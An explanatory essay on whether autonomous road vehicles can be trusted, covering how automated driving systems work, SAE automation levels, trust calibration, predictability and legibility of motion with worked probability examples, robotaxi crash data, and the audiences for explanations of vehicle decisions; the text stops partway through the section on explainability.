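# Predictability, explainability and accreditation as grounds for trusting autonomous land vehicles

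## Autonomous land vehicles, trust and the case for three requirements

An autonomous land vehicle is a road or off-road vehicle that, for some of its operation, drives without a human controlling or monitoring it. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. The American operator Waymo reports that its taxis have driven more than 200 million miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Autonomous land vehicles also include uncrewed vehicles that carry loads for soldiers.

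Autonomous land vehicles are heavy, can kill people, and share the road with people who never agreed to it. Many engineers, philosophers and regulators therefore hold that people should rely on such a vehicle only if it meets three requirements. It must be predictable, so that a given observer can correctly anticipate what it will do. It must be explainable, so that someone can give the reasons for its actions in a form the audience understands. And it must be accredited, which means an authority has formally decided that it may drive itself within a stated domain. Whether a vehicle can meet the first two requirements depends a good deal on how its makers built it.

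### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. In its classical form, an ADS is a chain of stages, each of which passes its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces this design from its origins to its current alternatives.

Suppose a car approaches a junction on a wet evening, with a cyclist riding along the kerb ahead. The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, such as a red light or a street sign. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to give the three-dimensional shape of the scene, while radar measures the speed of moving things and works through rain and fog. The software then locates the car, usually by matching the sensor data to a stored map. Perception identifies objects in the data, such as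 the cyclist, and estimates their distance and speed. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The cyclist, for example, may carry straight on or swing out around a parked van. Planning uses these forecasts to select a safe and reasonably comfortable path and speed for the car, for instance by slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

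In a modular system, engineers build these stages separately and specify what each one passes on. This makes failures easier to trace. If the car hits the cyclist, an engineer can check the intermediate results to find out whether perception missed her or prediction got her path wrong. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this design. Errors pass from one stage to the next, so one misread traffic light can lead to a bad path and then a collision. Information is also lost between stages, because perception typically outputs only a labelled box around each object. The planner would receive a box labelled "cyclist", but not the glance over her shoulder from which a human driver would know she is about to turn. A third drawback is that engineers can write only a limited number of rules, while new rare situations keep arising.

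An end-to-end model is a single learned network that turns sensor data into driving actions without hand-written intermediate stages. An early example, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), from 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction. In the 2020s, developers applied the same idea at a larger scale. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the industry's turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

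Training such a network usually takes two phases. It first learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, which gives it the habits that other drivers expect. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, largely on rare and dangerous cases and partly in simulation, with a numerical reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Both phases adjust the entire network at once to improve the final driving action. This training doesn't require any inner layer to represent a cyclist as a separate item, so nobody can simply look up whether the network registered one. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged this drawback in a talk reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said the company had worked on modular designs because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human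 values in driving were so hard to write as code.

The contrast is less clear than the two labels suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one of several surveys that classify the designs, calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many systems described that way still have distinct internal parts that are trained together.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid design in which engineers train the model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. The company presents this as a matter of principle ("You can't build trust with a black box"), and its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no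 refresh button. Waymo competes with firms that use single networks, so this is partly a sales argument. The checking layer is also partly learned, so the design reduces the problem of opacity but does not remove it.

### Assisted driving and self-driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary for how much a machine drives. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the feature is an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed, traffic and area conditions it is designed for, but a person must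 be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS needs no such person and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over, when it cannot continue safely. A Level 5 ADS is not limited to an ODD and can drive on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human could manage.

Assisted driving becomes self-driving between Levels 2 and 3, where the task of watching the road passes from the driver to the machine. How much steering the machine does is a poor guide to this division. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle an entire urban journey, yet the driver must monitor it throughout and remains responsible. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) notes that the older Autopilot is also a Level 2 driver support feature, not an ADS. A car using either feature is therefore not an autonomous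 land vehicle. J3016 assigns roles according to a feature's design rather than people's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver.

A level is also not a certification, because the manufacturer determines both the level and the ODD of its own feature, and J3016 sets no performance requirements. The April 2021 edition remains the common reference, although *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between what it makes clear and what its various audiences understand. The catalogue entry for J3016's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), marks that document for revision. J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" on the grounds that even the most advanced ADS follows algorithms and obeys its users, but roboticists and most of the literature on trust use the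 word.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust in an autonomous land vehicle is a person's willingness to rely on it even though it could harm them or others. That person may be a passenger, a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing, or a remote operator. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, considers a remote operator whose unmanned ground vehicle must escape a road network while evading a pursuer that its sensors detect only now and then. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes its decisions. Trust in this case is the operator's willingness to rely on the vehicle when the mission is at stake, for instance because the vehicle is carrying a valuable load.

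Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the vehicle and its makers that would justify relying on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) (XAI is short for explainable AI) describes trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a matter of the system's competence and reliability. Trust can therefore change while trustworthiness stays the same. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a trial at Jaguar Land Rover in which 25 volunteers each took nine short rides alone in a driverless pod, at roughly walking to jogging pace. On the fifth ride the pod drove at what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short and lost power. Reported trust dropped sharply, but by the seventh ride it was higher than before the stop. The pod had followed a pre-programmed route the whole time, including the stop, so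 its trustworthiness did not change between the fourth and fifth rides.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with what the vehicle can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces the notion to human-factors research of the 1980s, in particular Muir's work on operators of automated machinery. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A passenger who trusts a good vehicle because she liked the advertisement has the right level of trust by luck, since she would have trusted a bad one just as much. Experimenters usually test for calibration by making a system better or worse and measuring how far people rely on it. This is sensible, but people can rely on a system without trusting it. Somebody late for a flight, for example, may well ride in a car he distrusts.

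Trusting automation too much or too little does harm. In *Trust in Automation*, the standard reference on the subject, Lee and See (2004) call the first error misuse, where people rely on automation in ways that violate its critical assumptions, and the second disuse, where they reject capabilities it has.

Too much trust in a supervised driving system can injure someone. After a hundred trips in a Level 2 car without needing to intervene, a driver might conclude that watching is a formality and look down at her phone. Those trips are real evidence, but they don't show that supervision is unnecessary. By definition, a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to catch them, which she can't do if she isn't watching the road.

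Too little trust in autonomous vehicles could lead to avoidable injuries. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its vehicles had more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, its vehicles would have fewer than one such crash over a distance in which human drivers would have ten. People who refuse the vehicles and drive that distance themselves would then have at least nine more serious crashes, some of them injuring people who had no say in the choice. The figure is the company's own and holds at most for the cities where it operates, so the true difference is uncertain.

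Safety alone does not produce calibrated trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. But almost no one can fully understand such a system, and Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand in full. Passengers and pedestrians need less than an engineer's knowledge, and the three requirements are a proposal for what they do need.

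### The argument in four premises

The case can be set out as follows.

1. Justified reliance needs anticipation. A person is justified in relying on a machine that could injure them only if they can anticipate its behaviour well enough. The pedestrian steps out because she expects the approaching car to stop.
2. Where anticipation fails, reasons must be available. A car brakes hard on what looks like an empty road. Those with a stake in the event, from the passenger to a crash investigator, must be able to obtain the reasons in a form they can understand.
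3. Neither anticipation nor explanation holds everywhere. People may be able to anticipate and explain a vehicle's behaviour on a dry motorway and lose both abilities in heavy snow. Its use must therefore stay within a domain that an authority has checked.
4. Harm must have someone who answers for it. Some vehicles will injure people in spite of everything, and a person or organisation must then be answerable. Otherwise there is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

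People are therefore justified in trusting an autonomous land vehicle only if it is predictable, explainable and accredited, and if someone is accountable for what it does.

These claims state necessary conditions, so a vehicle could satisfy all of them and still not deserve trust for some other reason. The first three premises each yield one of the requirements. The fourth concerns people and institutions rather than any property of the vehicle itself, but it still depends on the other requirements. In *Driving responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles* (2022), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) treats explainability as a means to accountability and observes that existing law works by holding licensed human drivers accountable. Without a driver, that arrangement leaves nobody accountable, but an approval can fill the gap by naming a company that is.

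### Where the idea comes from

The closest early statement is by the computer scientist Michael Winikoff. In 2017 he asked in what situations people will appropriately trust autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and care robots, and proposed three prerequisites: recourse, explanation, and verification and validation.

Recourse is a way for people to obtain compensation when a system's decision harms them. Winikoff reasoned that no system is perfect, but that recourse lets people trust one that is merely good. In *How to make robots that we can trust*, a popular version of the argument published in The Conversation, he worries that lawsuits would pit individuals against multinational companies, and suggests insurance modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme instead.

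Explanation means that a person can ask why the system made a particular decision and get an answer they can understand. It matters most when the system's behaviour is correct but looks wrong. His example is software that assigns tasks to disaster rescuers, where an assignment may seem absurd to the individual rescuer but be right for the whole operation. He relied partly on an older study in which physicians rated a computer's ability to explain its advice above perfect accuracy. That evidence applies only partly to driving, because a physician can read the explanation before acting on the advice, while a passenger cannot read one before the vehicle acts.

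Verification and validation give assurance, before anyone uses a system, that it has certain key properties in all situations. Winikoff held that testing could not achieve this for complex autonomous behaviour and that developers would need formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about the software. Such a proof might guarantee that a car never accelerates when it has detected another car directly ahead. But if the sensors miss the car ahead, the software can satisfy this guarantee and still cause a crash.

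The popular article calls the prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet run the experiments that would test them. Its closing list names explanations, recourse and human values, while verification appears only in a remark about certification.

Explanation is the only item that clearly appears in both Winikoff's list and the three requirements. Verification is related to predictability, but a proof concerns the software, while predictability depends on who is observing. Engineers might prove that a car always keeps a safe gap, yet it could still startle every driver behind it. Winikoff's list also lacks a bounded domain and an authority to approve that domain. He wanted assurance for all situations, and he left regulation and certification outside the scope of his academic argument. He also excluded systems that learn and change over time, and noted that the formal techniques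 of the day could verify only small systems. Both limits matter more now that manufacturers retrain very large networks on fleet data and distribute the results as updates.

The three requirements also omit things, above all compensation. Under the fourth premise, someone must be answerable for an injury, but nobody has to pay for it. A no-fault fund could compensate an injured cyclist promptly without anyone answering for the injury, and a bankrupt manufacturer could accept all the blame and pay her nothing. Verification is included only as one kind of evidence that an authority might demand, and human values are not included at all.

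In a survey from the same year, Israelsen groups explanation, verification and certification as "assurances", properties or behaviours of a system that raise or lower a user's trust, and claims that at a high level they all have the same aim. If that is right, a vehicle with more of one assurance might need less of another. For example, a long and well-documented safety record might take the place of detailed explanations. The four premises don't allow this substitution, because each states a condition that must be met for reliance to be justified.

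## What it means for a vehicle to be predictable

Predictability depends on the observer even when humans drive. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the via del Babuino in Rome, where residents cross calmly between scooters and Fiats while tourists hesitate and then dash. Both groups face the same drivers, but the residents can anticipate them because they know the local habits.

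At least three groups want to predict different things about an autonomous land vehicle. Its developers want to predict what it will do in situations they never tested. Insurers want its failure rate to be stable, so that they can use last year's crashes to predict next year's. People near the vehicle want to know what it will do next, such as whether it will stop at a crossing.

### Three senses that come apart

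A vehicle can be predictable to one of these observers but not to the other two. For example, a fleet of taxis that all run the same learned network might brake hard for no visible reason about once every 100,000 miles. If that rate holds from year to year, the insurer can forecast the number of such stops and price the policy, but neither the engineers nor the driver behind can tell where the next one will happen.

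If engineers write a rule that a taxi must stop rather than leave its permitted area, they know what every taxi will do at the boundary, even at places where they never tested one, but other people don't. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports a Reddit post by a passenger in Miami, who wrote that roadworks had brought a Waymo to the edge of its area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while several cars swerved around it. The rule also wouldn't help an insurer much in predicting the number of such stops, since that depends on where the next roadworks are.

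Finally, a campus shuttle might brake early and gently and flash a light before it pulls away, so people who walk there every day can easily predict its next move. But if its maker replaces the network every fortnight, no version runs long enough to have a known failure rate, and nobody can say what the current one would do if a horse bolted in front of the shuttle.

The claim that people can justifiably rely on a vehicle only if they can anticipate its behaviour applies mainly to people near it. A pedestrian deciding whether to step out needs to know what this particular car is about to do, although a known failure rate can inform her expectations before the car has done anything. A rule that requires predictable behaviour, such as the one in Britain's draft safety principles, must specify which observer it protects.

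### Reliability, determinism and safety

A reliable car does what its makers designed it to do nearly every time. A stable failure rate is not enough, because a car that breaks down on one trip in ten, year after year, has a stable failure rate but is unreliable.

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can run a trained network this way, but to predict its output they would need to know the precise input in advance, and a camera never records exactly the same street twice. Randomness can be harmless. A car that waits a random time between two and three seconds at every stop sign is not deterministic, but everyone around it can still anticipate it well enough.

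Predictability doesn't imply safety either. Suppose a delivery vehicle never gives way to cyclists when it turns right. Its engineers can foresee the error, its collision rate is steady, and local cyclists have learned to hang back. The vehicle is predictable in all three senses, but it will eventually hit a cyclist who doesn't know about the error. People who do know can protect themselves, but they are left to do the work of avoiding the crash.

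### Predictable and legible motion

In robotics, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction to handwriting. People habitually scribble in their diaries, as their friends would expect, but they write more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

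The formulas start from a cost function $C$, which gives a number to every path $\xi$. It represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, for example the length of the path. If she knows that the robot is going from a start $S$ to a goal $G$, she expects the cheapest path:

$$I_P(G) = \arg\min_{\xi \in \Xi_{S \to G}} C[\xi]$$

Here $\Xi_{S \to G}$ is the set of all paths from $S$ to $G$. The predictability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

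$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

For legibility, the observer doesn't know the goal. She has seen the robot move from $S$ to its present position $Q$ and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal now is:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))} \cdot P(G)$$

$V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from $Q$ to $G$, $P(G)$ is her belief before the robot moved, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares reaching $G$ by way of the observed movement with reaching it by the best route from the start. A goal therefore becomes more probable if the movement so far has been an efficient way of getting there. Legibility is the average probability she gives to the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

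$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ favours early moments. For a movement of duration $T$, it can simply be $T - t$.

Predictability and legibility can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, people expect a direct reach, but they can't tell which bottle is the target until late in the motion. A reach that bends away from the other bottle reveals the target earlier, though it looks a little odd. A program that maximises legibility without limit can keep enlarging the bend until people conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost, $C[\xi] \leq \beta$, and call the permitted region a "trust region".

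They tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The legible path scored higher, 6.75 against 5.73, on a measure of how quickly and correctly participants guessed the target. Both effects were small, and the predictability result did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five newcomers how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. This is a problem for carmakers because the formulas use the observer's cost function, and pedestrians may differ as much in what they expect of cars as those five people did about HERB.

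### A pedestrian at a crossing

The same reasoning works for an approaching car if "will yield" and "won't yield" take the place of the two bottles. Say a pedestrian at the kerb gives a 0.6 chance that the car will yield. It starts to brake early. She thinks that a car which is going to yield brakes this early with probability 0.8, while one which isn't does so with probability 0.1, perhaps because it is about to turn off. Her new belief is

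$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{early braking}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.48}{0.52} \approx 0.92$$

Another car slows only slightly, and only when it is close. She thinks this almost as likely from a car that won't yield (0.4) as from one that will (0.5):

$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{late braking}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.30}{0.46} \approx 0.65$$

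A car that brakes early and one that brakes late may stop at the same line, but early braking shifts an observer's belief more because its likelihood ratio is eight to one, compared with five to four for late braking.

The legibility score also accounts for timing. Suppose each car takes four seconds to arrive, and the score is the average of her belief at the start of each second, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. For the first car, her belief starts at 0.6 and is 0.92 from the second reading on, which gives a score of 0.79. She learns almost nothing from the second car in time to use it, since her belief stays at 0.6 for three readings and reaches only 0.65 at the last, which gives a score of 0.61.

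Early braking is informative only if cars rarely brake for other reasons. If this type of car often brakes for no reason, she might raise the 0.1 to 0.4, and early braking would then lift her belief only to 0.75. Unexplained braking therefore makes the car harder to interpret for people in front of it, though it is usually discussed as a danger to drivers behind.

### Why learned systems are harder to predict

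A learned network's behaviour depends on its training examples, few of which show rare situations. Its developers can't tell from the code what it will do in one, because no one wrote a rule for it. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation from the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, illustrates such situations. Among 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, 144 involved the vehicle driving forward into something other than moving traffic. In 111 of these it hit a stationary or miscellaneous object, such as a chain across a car park, an automatic gate arm or fallen debris, one piece of which lodged in a wheel well and caught fire.

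A vehicle's behaviour can be hard for its developers to predict even if it crashes less often than a human driver would. Human drivers also hit unusual objects, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymo vehicles had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers.

Explicit rules don't remove the problem, because people write them with particular cases in mind. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's engineers had studied the Cruise case and made their vehicles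 less likely to move after a crash. If so, a change that made sense after the Cruise crash led to the wrong behaviour in Arizona.

A vehicle is also harder to predict if it isn't robust. A commentary in War on the Rocks defines a robust system as one in which small changes in input don't lead to large changes in output. Many driving decisions flip at a threshold. If a network puts the probability that a grey shape is a person at 0.49, the car might drive on, but if a puff of exhaust raises the figure to 0.51, it might brake hard. Hand-written software also has thresholds, but its programmers know where they put them. No one can test every small change in the input to a learned network that takes in millions of pixels.

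Sudden false detections do happen on the road. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* relays workplace-safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, on at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025. Zoox test drivers reported that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the software wrongly detected something. The injury count is hard to interpret without the miles driven, and a false detection can have other causes, such as a dirty sensor. But even test drivers, who spend their working days in these vehicles, failed to anticipate the sudden movements.

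A software update can change the behaviour of every car in a fleet overnight, whereas people change their driving slowly and one at a time. A pedestrian who has learned over a year how the taxis in her street behave may then be wrong about all of them, and last year's failure rate was measured on software that is no longer in use.

Shared software also makes failures more likely to happen at the same time. If 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexplained stop on any day, and the stops are independent, about one car stops each day. If a single shared fault causes every stop, all 1,000 cars stop on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average number of stops is the same, but an insurer or a fire brigade would plan very differently for each case. Something like the second case happened in Wuhan in April 2026, when robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go stopped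 all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. It isn't clear that a software update was responsible.

Once engineers have corrected a fault, they can also apply the correction to every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

### Do human drivers run into the back of automated vehicles?

If automated vehicles brake unexpectedly, we would expect the drivers behind to run into them, and crash data seem at first to fit this. In most of the crashes that companies reported to California between 2014 and 2017, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag, and found the same in 48 of them.

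*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare how often automated vehicles rear-end others with how often they are rear-ended. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

This might mean that other drivers hit automated vehicles unusually often, or that automated vehicles hardly ever hit anyone else. Either would produce the same ratio, so telling them apart requires the miles driven, which Teoh and colleagues had for Waymo. They counted only two-vehicle crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. Other vehicles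 ran into the back of Waymos 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they ran into human-driven vehicles. The second figure is uncertain because there were so few crashes, and the rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. But it doesn't support the idea that people run into Waymos more than they run into each other. The imbalance is large mostly because Waymos so rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

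Jang considered whether abrupt braking might distort the ratio and thinks the data show no sign of it. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, so they were not stopped unusually often. But this check could miss abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may still be moving when the car behind hits it, and the automated vehicles were moving more often.

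The individual reports are more helpful. Of the 48 Waymos in Understanding AI's review, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should expect a stationary car. Another six were yielding. Only two rear-end crashes may have followed braking for no good reason. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, the Waymo moved off, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why.

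The worst surprise in the same set of reports was a Waymo that stopped on a freeway. In October 2025, a routing error sent the car, which wasn't cleared for freeways, onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth tried and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle hit the Waymo, so a count of rear-end collisions with Waymos would omit this crash. The mileage comparison by Teoh and colleagues also excludes freeways, where an unexpected stop is most dangerous.

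### Can people exploit a car that always yields?

A different worry is that a car can be too predictable. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, treats a pedestrian crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian who faces a human driver usually gives way, even when she has the right of way, because she would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A self-driving car is neither drunk nor distracted, and it obeys the law, so she can step out knowing that it will stop.

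A simple calculation shows how much depends on certainty. Let the few seconds she saves by crossing now be worth $b$, and let being hit cost her $L$. If she would have no second chance to get out of the way, stepping out pays only if her belief $p$ that the car will yield satisfies

$$p \cdot b > (1-p) \cdot L, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+b}$$

If being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, her belief that the car will yield must be above 0.999. The 0.92 from the earlier example is far too low, so she waits for the car to slow further. With a car that always yields and has enough room to stop, her belief is above the threshold before the car begins to slow.

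Millard-Ball expects that pedestrians would then cross wherever they liked, cyclists would take the whole lane, and self-driving cars might cut in front of one another because each could count on the other to brake. Car travel through a dense city centre would become slow.

This prediction comes from a model and rests on assumptions. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes one that Millard-Ball acknowledged, that people can tell which cars drive themselves. If they can't, they will keep waiting to see whether the car slows. That was a reasonable reservation in 2016, but it applies less to today's robotaxis, which have visible sensors and often the company's name on the side. Pedestrians must still leave the car enough distance to brake, which rules out the most reckless version of the tactic.

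Even if the prediction is right, makers could not defend designing a less predictable car. To deter a pedestrian with a threshold of 0.999, the car would have to fail to yield to at least one in every 1,000 people who step out, which means running some of them over. A car that only pretended it might not yield would stop deterring people as soon as they saw through it. The remedies Millard-Ball discusses change the street rather than the car. A city could put up fences and fine jaywalkers, or accept the shift and give more of its centre to people on foot, which he presents as an opportunity.

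Exploitation of this kind is hardly a reason to distrust the car. It mostly delays passengers, though braking hard for someone who steps out can also hurt them. The problem is more serious for a military vehicle that an enemy wants to stop.

### Danks on two kinds of trust

The philosopher David Danks doubts that predictability can justify as much trust as people base on it. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017), he distinguishes two grounds for trust. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, even if he doesn't know why. He trusts his wife because he understands her values and beliefs, although she sometimes surprises him.

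Danks argues that an autonomous system makes substantive decisions of its own, so it can act in ways people don't expect, which is also why people would want one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won a game against the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human would have played. But even good surprises undermine trust that rests on knowing what will happen. Danks concludes that strong trust based on predictability alone is arguably possible only for machines that are merely automatic.

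People can often predict one another's behaviour by understanding their reasons, because they all think in roughly the same way. They can't simply do the same with a car, which doesn't think as they do. When a ball rolls into the road, most human drivers slow down in case a child runs after it. A car may register only an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing. A passenger who had watched the car drive well for months, and concluded that it was a careful driver, would wrongly expect it to slow down.

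Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, apply the distinction to autonomous weapons. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, reports that they accept predictability may be enough for simple tools in well-defined settings. Once a system learns and changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, operators need something closer to trust between people.

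One reply is that Danks asks for predictions that are too detailed. People could predict that AlphaGo would make a legal move and try to win, even though nobody foresaw the move it made. Similarly, a pedestrian doesn't need to know which path a car will take around a parked van, as long as she knows that it won't drive through an occupied crossing. This reply seems partly right, and it shows that autonomy and useful predictability can coexist. The ball in the road is a harder case, because even the passenger's coarse prediction, that the car will slow down, is wrong. The reply works only if the limits on the car's behaviour hold in rare situations, and developers of learned systems find that hard to guarantee.

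A second reply is that "adapt" can refer to planning or to learning, a distinction Roff and Danks themselves draw in the slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. A car can work out a new route around roadworks without changing its software. If a manufacturer retrains the network centrally and sends it out as an update, the car's behaviour changes in steps, and someone can test each new version before its release. The argument has most force for a machine that learns while in use.

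The two kinds of trust may also leave out trust in the people behind the machine. According to a paper on military AI from RUSI, a British defence think tank, people can trust a machine based on expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. The paper adds that performance and reliability are not enough, and that organisation, culture and leadership matter too. An airline passenger doesn't know how the autopilot works and can't predict each correction it makes. She relies on the people who build, maintain and inspect the aircraft, whose reasons she can understand. Passengers in a driverless taxi could similarly rely on its makers and inspectors, provided those people deserve their trust.

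Roff and Danks propose training that teaches operators how the system makes decisions, more transparent design, and continuous evaluation. A soldier or remote operator can receive this training, but a pedestrian who meets the vehicle for the first time has to predict what it will do from its movements alone.

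## How a vehicle's decisions can be explained

A pedestrian who has to predict a vehicle's behaviour from its movements alone will sometimes be wrong, and may then want to know why it acted as it did. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for the robotaxi developer Motional, Tomov (2026) imagines a car that suddenly brakes to a halt on a clear road in perfect weather. A driver, a passenger and a test engineer would all wonder whether it had detected a hazard they couldn't see or had malfunctioned, but they would need different answers.

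### Who asks, and what they need

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the audiences for explanations into end-users, such as passengers and pedestrians; technical groups, such as developers; and regulators, a group that includes insurers.

A passenger needs a short explanation within seconds, such as "stopping for a cyclist on the right". An engineer investigating the same stop the next day has hours to do so and needs to know which part of the software to repair. If there was no cyclist, the engineer can learn only that something went wrong from the explanation given to the passenger. The engineer still has to find out what in the sensor data caused the false detection and whether it will happen again.

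Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, calls an explanation local if it concerns a single input and global if it concerns the model as a whole. A regulator deciding whether to approve a vehicle needs something close to a global explanation, for instance of what makes the vehicle brake in rain as well as in sunshine. Even many good local explanations won't provide this if they all come from dry roads.

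After a crash, the vehicle's records may be the only account of what happened. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the Molly problem, a test case from the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and nobody sees it. Investigators would want to know what the vehicle detected and which road rules and signs it acted on. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has recommended, according to guidance from the University of York, that investigators should be able to interrogate a vehicle's decision-making system after an incident, and that the vehicle should store key data from before, during and after it. Molly's lawyer would then have to explain those data in terms a court can follow. *Explanations for Lawyers* proposes research into which explanations lawyers need in such cases.

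### Explainability, transparency and justification

Explainability means giving reasons that an audience can understand, whereas transparency means only that information about the system is open to inspection. A company could publish all ten billion numbers in its driving network, and nobody would learn from them why a taxi braked. A model is interpretable if an expert can follow its workings directly, as with a short list of if-then rules. Omeiza and colleagues don't expect laypeople to understand even such a model quickly, so a passenger would still need an explanation in ordinary language.

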